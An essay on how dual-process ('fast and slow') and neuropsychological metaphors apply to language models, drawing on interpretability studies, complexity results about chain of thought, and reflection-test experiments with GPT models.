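# What neuropsychological and dual-process metaphors get right and wrong about language models

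## How language models answer and how to test a comparison with the mind

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Because these systems converse, solve problems and make mistakes in fluent prose, researchers and commentators often describe them in terms that psychologists and neurologists coined for people. Some draw on dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, effortful kind, and claim that language models have only the fast kind. Others compare models to neurological patients who confabulate, meaning that they give false accounts without intending to deceive or realizing that the accounts are false. Still others liken a model to a person who reasons well but has no gut feelings to guide choices, or to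 a mind that is unaware of what it does not know. Much of the dispute is about whether language models have a reflective system, which is a process that monitors a first answer, can hold it back and can replace it after further work.

Such language is common in the research literature. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) used a small language model to score whether "he" or "she" would fit the system better than "it" in each sentence of an abstract, and counted the abstracts with at least one such sentence. Among computer science abstracts that mention large language models, the share rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. They regard the habit as useful in some places and limiting in others. Telling useful comparisons from limiting ones requires checking each against what happens when a model answers.

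### From a prompt to an answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, so that what the network has computed at "Dallas" can reach the position of "is". It also has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the earlier contributions in place. If $h_0$ is the starting vector at some position, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the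 MLP of layer $k$ add there, then after $L$ layers the vector is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describes this running sum as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights, the settings learned in training, stay fixed during use.

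The network turns the final vector at the last position into a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one such run, from the text so far to a probability for each possible next token. It goes through the layers once, in order, and no layer's output feeds back into an earlier layer.

A forward pass yields a distribution, and a separate procedure then picks a token from it. The usual formula is

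$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how far the probability spreads beyond the favourite. Suppose "Austin" has probability 0.9 and "Houston" 0.1 at a temperature of 1. A procedure that always takes the top token writes "Austin" every time, while random sampling writes "Houston" one time in ten. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution that a model has learned with the particular samples someone happens to see. The warning applies with some force to psychological comparisons, since one wrong reply may be an unlucky draw from a distribution that mostly favours the right answer. Once the procedure has picked a token, the software appends it to the text and runs the next forward pass.

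### Written steps and post-training

On harder problems, a model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Each step becomes input to later forward passes, which can build on results that a single pass did not reach. Users first prompted models to do this with instructions like "Think step by step". Reasoning models do it without such instructions because their developers have trained them, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs), to write a long chain of thought before answering.

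Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, call the chain of thought at best a partial and unreliable record of the process behind the output. The written steps may still help the model, even if they don't describe its computation accurately, because later passes can use them as input.

This kind of reinforcement learning is part of post-training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights so that it predicts the next token over a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they then train the base model on example instructions and replies, and use rewards based on human preferences and rewards for correct solutions. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a separate filter that could be removed to reveal a neutral model.

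Post-training does not change everything inside a model, though. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions and finds that both store factual knowledge in the same locations. The direction in activation space that tracks truthfulness was also nearly the same, but the direction for refusing requests was different. "Entropy neurons", which researchers have linked to how spread out the output distribution is, did not account for the changes in confidence.

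A statement about "language models" may be true of a base model but false of a chatbot built from it. The chatbot may also include search tools, filters or a program that checks answers, and a reflective step could happen in any of these rather than in the network.

### Tools for looking inside

Researchers often cannot tell from behaviour alone how a model produces an answer, because two models with identical outputs may run very different computations. But they can also read and change a model's activations directly, on a far larger scale than neurologists can read and change activity in a patient's brain.

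A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that later layers use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as a main limitation of the method. A flexible enough probe may even succeed by learning the task itself, so careful researchers also train a probe on random labels and check that it does much worse. Failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form the probe cannot read.

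Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses a piece of information. In steering, they add a vector to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and record how behaviour changes as the strength $\alpha$ varies. The vector $v$ is often the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of prompts. If behaviour shifts as expected, the direction has causal influence, but adding the vector may have disturbed several things at once, and a direction that works in one setting may fail in another. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another and measure the effect on the output, which shows where in the network a difference between two inputs matters. If the output doesn't change, the same information may have reached the output through another part of the network.

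A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations by combining a few items at a time from a large dictionary. These items are called features, and many correspond to concepts that a person can name. Researchers can use features to form hypotheses about what the parts of a computation might be, but they still have to intervene on the model to confirm that it relies on them. The dictionary is also not unique, since Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features come out the same when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

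For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace the model's MLPs, and found features for Texas active between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". A probe might also have detected Texas. To test whether the model used this step, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate step within a single forward pass, alongside a shortcut that also led towards "Austin". The examples in their paper are success cases, and the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

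### Same behaviour, same function, same mechanism

"The model does what people do" can mean at least three things, in increasing order of strength.

- Same behaviour: given the same task, the model's outputs resemble people's. High scores are not enough for this. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) separates human-level performance from human-like performance, which also requires similar errors and similar patterns of uncertainty.
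- Same function: some process in the model does the job that some process does in a person, such as holding back a doubtful first answer, whatever it consists of and however it works.
- Same mechanism: the model does that job by the same steps, on the same kind of internal representation.

The philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same basic architecture. Richardson and colleagues consider strong equivalence too demanding a standard for comparing a brain with a transformer (the network behind current language models), and propose an intermediate grade based on seven features of process, such as trial and revision. A claim that two systems share a function is more modest, since it concerns one job at a time. Sameness of mechanism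 is also hard to determine in practice because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, neural networks blur the line between an algorithm and the hardware that runs it.

A language model can match human behaviour without having the mental function that people would assume produces it. Centaur is a language model that psychologists trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits their choices when researchers remove the task instructions or replace them with misleading ones, which suggests that the fit does not depend on what the instructions mean. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns more generally that a model may reproduce the behaviour in an experiment but lack the mental capacity that the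 experimenters wanted to measure. Some matches may be more than superficial. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of language models as models of human language, points to a growing body of work that finds parallels between the representations linguists posit and those that emerge in neural networks.

Addition is a clear example of matching behaviour produced by a different mechanism. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude answers 95, as a schoolchild would, and when asked how, it describes the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its own research, reports a different procedure inside the forward pass. One path estimates the sum roughly while a parallel path works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from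 explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them without that guidance.

Other models add in ways that look even stranger. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm, which in effect combines angles. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February. It represents each number as positions on several circles, which track the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. It adds on all the circles at once, so 8 + 6 gives 0 on the circle for 2, and 4 on the circles for 5 and 10. Shifting the model's activations along the circles changed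 the month in its answer, which is evidence that the model uses them, though the researchers had to push the activations to many times their natural size.

Models can add differently when they write out their working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorts 5,598 pieces of written reasoning about 101 addition problems with four-digit and six-digit numbers. In 405 of them, the model records a digit of the answer and any new carry, and in 195 it explicitly adds a carry from an earlier column. These written steps follow the method taught in school. The claim that language models add the way pupils do is therefore roughly right about some chains of thought but wrong about the forward passes that researchers have examined. Claims about reflection should also separate the two, because a model could lack a checking step within a forward pass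 and still check its work in writing.

### When a comparison has predicted something

Almost any comparison between language models and the mind can look good in hindsight. A comparison has predictive value only if it led to a specific prediction that could have failed and that did not follow equally well from an account without psychology. It is misleading if it led people to expect, look for or rule out the wrong thing.

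The comparison "models make mistakes, as people do" fails the first requirement, because no particular mistake would count against it. The requirement about rival accounts rules out more comparisons than one might expect. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, so the training data alone would lead one to predict much human-like output. Chain-of-thought prompting is harder to judge. The analogy with a person working through a problem produced useful ideas, but the benefit also follows from the fact that written steps give the model more forward passes and somewhere to put intermediate results. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the same analogy narrowed research by making it seem natural that a model must reason in words. They point to later work that instead feeds the network's final internal vector back in as the next input.

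Accounts that avoid psychology can mislead too. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, they expected it to improvise and choose the rhyme only at the end of the line, because a next-word predictor seemed to have no reason to look further ahead. Instead, they found features for candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit", at the line break before the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Comparing the model to a poet who settles on the rhyme first would have given a correct prediction, specific enough that it could have been wrong. It is less clear whether the comparison would have met the remaining condition. Information about where a line is heading helps a network predict the words on the way there, so training on next-token prediction could explain the planning without the analogy. The features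 also appeared in only about half of the poems the team investigated, either because the model does not always plan or because the tool missed them.

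## Fast and slow thinking in human psychology

The claim that language models think fast but not slow is based on a theory that psychologists have been revising for fifty years. The theory began with puzzles that most people get wrong in the same way. In one, by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 3 could. Only around 10% of people get this right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, which the rule mentions, and then justify their choice using the logic of the task. Wason and Jonathan Evans suggested in 1975 that people choose the cards through one kind of process and come up with their reasons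 through another.

Similar theories followed in research on reasoning, learning and social judgement. Steven Sloman (1996) proposed that an associative and a rule-based process run side by side, so a person can be drawn to two contradictory answers at once. In 1999 Keith Stanovich brought together about a dozen of these theories and labelled their two sets of properties System 1 and System 2. He and Richard West also found that people who resist the tempting answer tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels famous.

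Evans and Stanovich both stopped using the terms "System 1" and "System 2" because "System 1" sounds like a single system, while fast thinking draws on many. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) refers instead to Type 1 and Type 2 processes, which leaves open how many brain systems each type involves. It is the best source on what defenders of the theory are committed to. It was also the second most cited paper published in any Sage journal in 2013, according to Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024).

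### What defines the two types

Evans and Stanovich define a Type 1 process as autonomous. Once triggered, it runs without controlled attention, so it makes little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information during a task. A Type 2 process depends on working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes, so that one can reason about an imagined case without mistaking it for the real one. The other features commonly listed for each type are correlates, which often accompany it but don't define it.

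| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; needs no working memory | Needs working memory; decouples supposition from belief |
| Typical correlates | Fast, parallel, nonconscious, associative, biased | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based, correct by the usual norms |

Speed is only a correlate of Type 1 processing, because people can also apply explicit rules in working memory quickly and carelessly. Bias is also only a correlate. Type 1 processes give good answers in what Evans and Stanovich call a benign environment, where people have learned from practice which cues to trust, and poor ones where the cues are misleading or someone else, such as an advertiser, has arranged them. Emotion is even further from the definition. Evans (2008) left it off a list of features, though he remarked that it would clearly belong with System 1. In Evans and Stanovich's 2013 table,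 basic emotions appear only among the extra features that some authors attribute to an evolutionarily "old mind".

The evidence for two distinct types of thinking comes partly from experiments that set logic against belief. In studies by Evans and others, 71% of participants accepted this invalid argument: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form that concluded that some millionaires are not rich people. Time pressure, or a second task that fills working memory, makes people rely more on belief and less on logic. This shift is evidence for two types because merely making the task harder should produce more guessing, which would weaken the influence of both belief and logic. Brain imaging also links belief-based and logic-based answers to different regions.

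### How slow thinking steps in

Theories that accept the two types differ on how the types interact. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all favour a default-interventionist model, in which a problem prompts a quick Type 1 answer that becomes the default. Type 2 reasoning may then intervene, but it must both suppress the default and work out a better answer. Often Type 2 reasoning never starts, because working memory is limited and people are "cognitive misers" who swap a hard question for an easier one. People are also less likely to rethink an answer that feels right, even on tasks where that feeling is unrelated to accuracy. Evans and Stanovich reject Sloman's parallel model partly because the fast process would always have to wait for the slow one before a conflict between them could be resolved.

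Stanovich divides Type 2 thinking into the algorithmic mind and the reflective mind. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to suppress a response, sustain a supposition and compute an alternative. The reflective mind consists of the goals and habits that start this work, such as a tendency to collect evidence before deciding or to weigh the pros and cons of a choice. Psychologists measure the capacity with intelligence tests and these habits with questionnaires about thinking style.

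People can have the capacity to reason well without the disposition to use it. In a 2010 study by Evans and colleagues, participants of higher ability suppressed their belief bias only when the experimenters specifically told them to reason logically. A system could therefore be able to compute the right answer but rarely check its first one, or be inclined to check but unable to do better. Telling participants to think carefully also supplies some of the disposition, so good performance after such an instruction is mainly evidence of capacity.

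### The bat and the ball

The best-known illustration of the default-interventionist model is a problem from a test that Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, the bat costs $x + 1$, so

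$$x + (x + 1) = 1.10, \qquad 2x = 0.10, \qquad x = 0.05.$$

The ball costs 5 cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes Kahneman's conclusion that many people trust their intuitions too much and find mental effort mildly unpleasant. On this view, people who answer 5 cents also thought of 10 cents first, but noticed something was wrong and corrected it.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, directly tested this claim about the order of events. They used a two-response design that Valerie Thompson and colleagues had introduced, in which participants answer the same problem twice. Participants give the first answer under a tight deadline while holding something else in memory, which leaves little chance to deliberate. They can take as long as they like over the second. If correct answers come from deliberate correction, people who finish with the right answer should have started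 with the wrong one.

Across a range of reasoning problems, many people whose final answer was correct had already answered correctly under a deadline. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, ran seven studies on the bat-and-ball problem and also found that some people reached the correct answer intuitively.

The problem is still hard. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, participants worked through 50 standard and control versions of it, and both their first hunches and their considered answers mostly stayed wrong throughout. The few who did learn to correct themselves applied the solution immediately from then on. So only a minority of people succeed, and much of that minority does so without visible correction. Slow thinking corrects some answers, but less often than the standard account suggests.

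### De Neys's critique

Building on these results, Wim De Neys, who co-wrote the two-response studies, makes a broader criticism in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023). He objects to what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that in cases of conflict only deliberation, not intuition, can produce a particular answer. He finds the same assumption in theories of moral judgement and cooperation, and little support for it in any of these fields. In one of the largest studies of reasoning bias, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), restricting deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%.

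He attributes this to practice. Schools teach ratios and fractions explicitly, and after enough repetition the right answer can come as automatically as the tempting wrong one. His explanation partly agrees with Evans and Stanovich, who already counted rules practised until they become automatic as Type 1. But it makes a correct answer weaker evidence of slow thinking.

People who answer wrongly may also sense a conflict that their answer doesn't show. Suppose a small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray offers a 10% chance and the large one 9%, but many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. In a control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so it has both more red marbles and the better odds. People who choose wrongly in the first version tend to take longer and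 feel less confident than they do in the control version, even when time pressure or a memory task leaves little room for deliberation. *Second-guess* (Bago, Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) examined the same error signal in the bat-and-ball problem. A few studies have failed to find the effect. Where it does occur, people have detected a conflict but still answered wrongly, which means that detecting a problem is separate from correcting it.

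De Neys also asks what switches slow thinking on. If Type 2 reasoning starts when its answer conflicts with the intuitive one, it must already have run to produce that answer. Having a third system monitor for conflict doesn't help, because it would need the Type 2 answer too. A light version of deliberation could do the monitoring only if it could find the answer with little effort, but then the answer wouldn't require hard work. The claim that people never switch by themselves is at least coherent, but it doesn't explain the people who do.

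His own proposal is that the trigger is a conflict between two intuitions. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be their strengths, each between 0 and 1, and define uncertainty as

$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|.$$

Deliberation begins when $U$ passes a threshold. For a person whose threshold is 0.7, intuitions with strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 give a $U$ of 0.4, so the person gives the stronger answer without deliberating. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, $U$ is 0.9 and the person deliberates. If deliberation lowers the weaker strength to 0.3, $U$ falls to 0.5 and deliberation ends. Deliberation can also raise $U$, for instance when someone looks for a reason to keep the tempting answer and fails to find one. If they do find one, their answer will be wrong even though they deliberated.

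De Neys accepts that the case against exclusivity has a weakness, since nobody can be certain that a participant did not deliberate before the deadline. The theory does not specify when intuition ends, so a defender can always reply that the deadline was too long. De Neys takes this to mean that no experiment could refute exclusivity, which is as much a problem for its defenders as for him.

The published replies raise different objections. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, say that research on how people track what others believe provides abundant evidence for exclusivity. Experimenters in that field record indirect reactions as well as explicit answers. Dewey thinks De Neys argues against too strong a version of exclusivity. In Dewey's view, intuition might produce an answer that people usually select only after deliberating, and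 a theory could identify which answers are likely to need deliberation without implying that any always do. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, agrees with De Neys about exclusivity but doubts the experiments on both sides, because observing one process interfere with another reveals little about what either can do alone. Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior*, object to the framework itself and argue that researchers should test which features a process has instead of inferring them from its type.

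Dewey's point seems right, and it limits what the two-response results show. They are strong evidence against the idea that a correct answer must come from correcting an initial one, but much weaker evidence against the idea that deliberation makes some answers more likely.

### Do the features belong together?

Sherman and Klein's complaint is related to an older and more serious objection. In 2009, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that the features on the two lists do not reliably occur together. If knowing that a process is unconscious gives us no information about whether it is also fast or unintentional, then "Type 1" is only a label for a list of features rather than a kind of process. In a 2018 rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh say that nobody has ever shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control correlate in the way the typology requires.

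Counterexamples are easy to find. Sorensen (2016), in *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, repeats one from the philosopher Richard Samuels. People judge the size of Arabic numerals in about 200 milliseconds, apparently involuntarily. This looks like Type 1, but the numerals are far too recent to fit the "evolved early" entry on the same list. A theorist could resolve one such mismatch by dropping the entry. But Sorensen argues that most of the list has mismatches, and that the two types are therefore probably not natural kinds, meaning groupings that reflect how the mind is actually divided.

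Defenders answer that the critics are attacking a claim the theory doesn't need. In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, say that the theory needs only one feature that divides processes into two types, and that no other feature has to correlate with it. Melnikoff and Bargh reply that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else cannot yield any predictions. They also quote papers in which the same defenders still describe Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding.

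Both sides overstate their case. Evans and Stanovich do make predictions from working memory. Loading it should hurt performance on problems that need abstract reasoning and have a tempting wrong answer, and should matter much less where an easy cue gives the right one. Correlations with intelligence should appear and disappear under the same conditions, and they mostly do. But these predictions rely on some features occurring together, at least in specified circumstances, so the defenders cannot easily claim that the features need not align. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, adds that their default-interventionist model looks much like the single-process theory it was meant to defeat.

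The definition also fits Type 2 better than Type 1. Type 2 processes all depend on working memory. Type 1 covers everything that doesn't, including conditioning, specialised modules and overlearned rules, and Evans and Stanovich concede that these have little in common besides autonomy. The two types may also differ less than the definition suggests. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* treats slow thinking as fast thinking with working memory added.

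### What a careful borrower may take

The correlates alone can support opposite conclusions about a language model. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines", partly because they generate text one token at a time, while other writers think the same models have only System 1. Slowness and serial output suggest Type 2, and association suggests Type 1, but none of these is a defining feature. A better test would be to find something in the model that functions as working memory, interfere with it, and see which answers change. The belief-bias experiments suggest looking for a shift towards the tempting answer, beyond a general rise in errors.

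Researchers have given language models the bat-and-ball problem and others like it, but it is easy to read too much into the scores. People who answer correctly often do so immediately, and people who answer wrongly can sense that something is off. To learn more than the score, an experimenter needs control versions in which the intuitive answer is correct, and a way to compare the first answer with the last.

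The most useful idea here is probably that a reflective system does several separate jobs, and that the disposition to start them is separate too. People manage some of these without the others. Because these distinctions concern function, we can ask which of them apply to a language model without first deciding whether its processes are Type 1 or Type 2.

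## The argument that language models have only a fast system

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, said in his banquet speech that the new AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". In the same sentence, as transcribed in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*, he also predicted highly intelligent and knowledgeable assistants, so he was not claiming that such systems would never reason, though others have claimed this.

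In *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues build on Hinton's remark to argue that language models are human System 1 scaled up, meaning that they are fast, associative and persuasive but cannot reflect or correct themselves. They say intuition and language models recognise patterns and work only in familiar domains, while reasoning and conventional programming follow rules and can handle novelty. They think more data or computing power cannot fix the models' limits, so human users have to supply the missing reflection. A weakness of their contrast is that it treats reasoning as transparent and auditable. Many computer programs are, but Wason's card experiments suggested that people often invent their reasons separately from their choices. They also leave out chain of thought, although reasoning models had been available for about a year.

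Older versions of the argument came from AI researchers. In a 2019 lecture, Yoshua Bengio described the deep learning of the time as good at System 1 tasks and made System 2 a goal for research. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out that a language model spends the same amount of computation on each token, while a person can think for longer about a harder question. LeCun also argued that errors build up. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer off course for good, and these errors are independent, then an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course with probability

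$$P = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.001$, a 100-token answer is correct 90% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time.

These writers emphasise different points, but together they suggest the following argument:

1. A language model predicts by association, continuing a text with whatever tends to follow similar text.
2. It spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question is.
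3. A process like this cannot check or correct its own output.
4. Therefore, language models have no reflective system.

The argument depends largely on whether "a process like this" means one forward pass or the whole sequence of passes that produces an answer. A sequence of passes may be able to do things that a single pass cannot.

### Inference and planning in one pass

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, but doesn't determine how the network arrives at its prediction. The Dallas experiment showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku can work out an intermediate step, Texas, before answering "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the parts of this computation were separable. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that prepare the model to name a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse.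 The model therefore used separate parts of the network to work out which state was involved and what kind of answer to give, then combined the results.

Going from Dallas to Texas to Austin could be described as two associations in a row, but a person who works out the answer also goes from the city to the state to its capital. If such a chain counts as associative, then being associative doesn't rule out reasoning. If only a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" counts, then the claim that this model is purely associative is false, because the model goes through Texas as well as using a direct link.

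Models other than Claude also have this kind of internal structure. *A Implies B* (2024) traces how language models solve problems in propositional logic, where the answer follows from combining given facts and rules. It finds similar but not identical mechanisms in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B.

The rhyming experiment is further evidence against pure word-by-word improvisation. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The planned ending also influenced the words leading up to it.

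The model represented more than one possible ending before it wrote the line, which the simplest associative account would not predict. But planning an answer is different from checking one, and the experiment does not show the model reaching an answer, detecting an error in it and replacing it.

### How much computation an answer gets

LeCun's point about fixed computation is nearly right for a single token. Attention takes more computation as the text grows, but the number of layers stays the same. The relevant measure is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. A 60-layer model that answers immediately has a serial depth of 60 layers, whether it is asked to add 2 and 2 or prove a theorem.

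A longer prompt doesn't increase this depth, because information never moves back down the stack within a pass. Writing a token does bring information back down, because the token that comes out at the top goes in again at the bottom. If a model has $L$ layers and has written $N$ tokens, the greatest possible serial depth behind its next token is

$$D_{\max} = L(N+1).$$

For $L = 60$ and $N = 500$, that is 30,060 layers, or about 500 times the depth of an immediate answer.

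The model will rarely get the full benefit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each written token can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, back to the first layer. Later passes can also read the much richer activations at earlier positions, but this adds no depth. The written tokens must therefore record something useful, such as an intermediate result. Five hundred tokens of fixed filler would not help the model carry out a long chain of dependent steps.

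The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$. This class contains problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is.

Suppose someone lines up five cups, reads out a list of rearrangements, and asks where each cup ends up. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits, that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve this problem for lists of every length if it has to answer immediately. It can if it writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, because it can then read the latest order instead of using its layers to recompute it. More generally, $T$ written steps are enough to simulate a circuit with $T$ gates, as long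 as $T$ grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input.

What a transformer can compute depends heavily on the number of steps it takes. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If their number is proportional to the input length, they are enough to recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could recognise. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result, transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

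*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) starts from an earlier result that relates written steps to running time. For an input of length $n$ and $r(n)$ written steps,

$$\mathsf{TIME}(r(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(r(n)^2 + n^2).$$

If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can decide a problem in about $r(n)$ steps, some transformer can decide it by writing about $r(n)$ tokens. A Turing machine needs at most roughly $r(n)^2 + n^2$ steps, ignoring small factors, to decide any problem that a transformer can decide with that many tokens. With no bound on the number of written tokens, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

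These theorems concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights. They don't show that training will find that setting, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* stresses, or that a trained model will write the steps when it needs them. Many of the results also fix the number of steps in advance. But the theorems do refute the inference that a model with fixed computation per token must also have fixed computation per answer.

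### What the reflection tests found

Early experiments seemed to support the view that models only think fast. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) used new versions of the bat-and-ball problem and two similar puzzles to make it less likely that models could recall the answers. In one, a patch of moss doubles in size every day and takes 264 days to cover a rock, and the model has to say when it covered half. The tempting answer is 132 days, but the right one is 263. On 150 such problems, the text-davinci-003 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer 86.7% of the time.

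GPT-3's successors did far better. On a set of 200 tasks that also included 50 questions with false assumptions, such as where whales have their gills, GPT-3 got 10.5% right, ChatGPT 79.5% and GPT-4 97%.

Hagendorff and Fabi also changed the wording to find out what was misleading GPT-3. When they removed the phrase "more than" from the bat-and-ball type of problem, GPT-3 got every one right. Removing the phrase also makes the problem easier, because if the bat costs $1, subtracting $1 from $1.10 gives the right price for the ball. The result suggests that GPT-3 had been doing that subtraction on the original problems too, much as people replace a hard question with an easier one. When they removed "doubles" or "triples" from the growth problems, it got 98% right.

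The published version of the research, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), used some different problems and added human participants. It also tested the effects of encouraging or preventing written reasoning. The table gives the main results for the 150 reflection problems.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
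|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-4, told to answer briefly without explaining | 88% | 10% |

GPT-3 never wrote out its reasoning on these problems until the researchers told it to use algebra, and then it always did. Its share of tempting answers fell by 51 percentage points, but its share of correct answers rose by only 23, because it often chose a poor method or made mistakes carrying it out. Like people, GPT-3 could avoid the tempting answer without finding a better one.

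Preventing written reasoning had a smaller effect. GPT-4's accuracy fell from a baseline of 95% to 88%, and ChatGPT-3.5's did not change significantly. Most of their correct answers therefore did not depend on written steps. Practice may explain much of this success, as De Neys suggests it does for people. Even GPT-3 improved sharply when the prompt included solved examples, from 2% to 92% after two examples on one type of problem and from 0% to 78% after thirty on the bat-and-ball type. These problems are so similar that a model could learn a short formula and apply it without reflecting.

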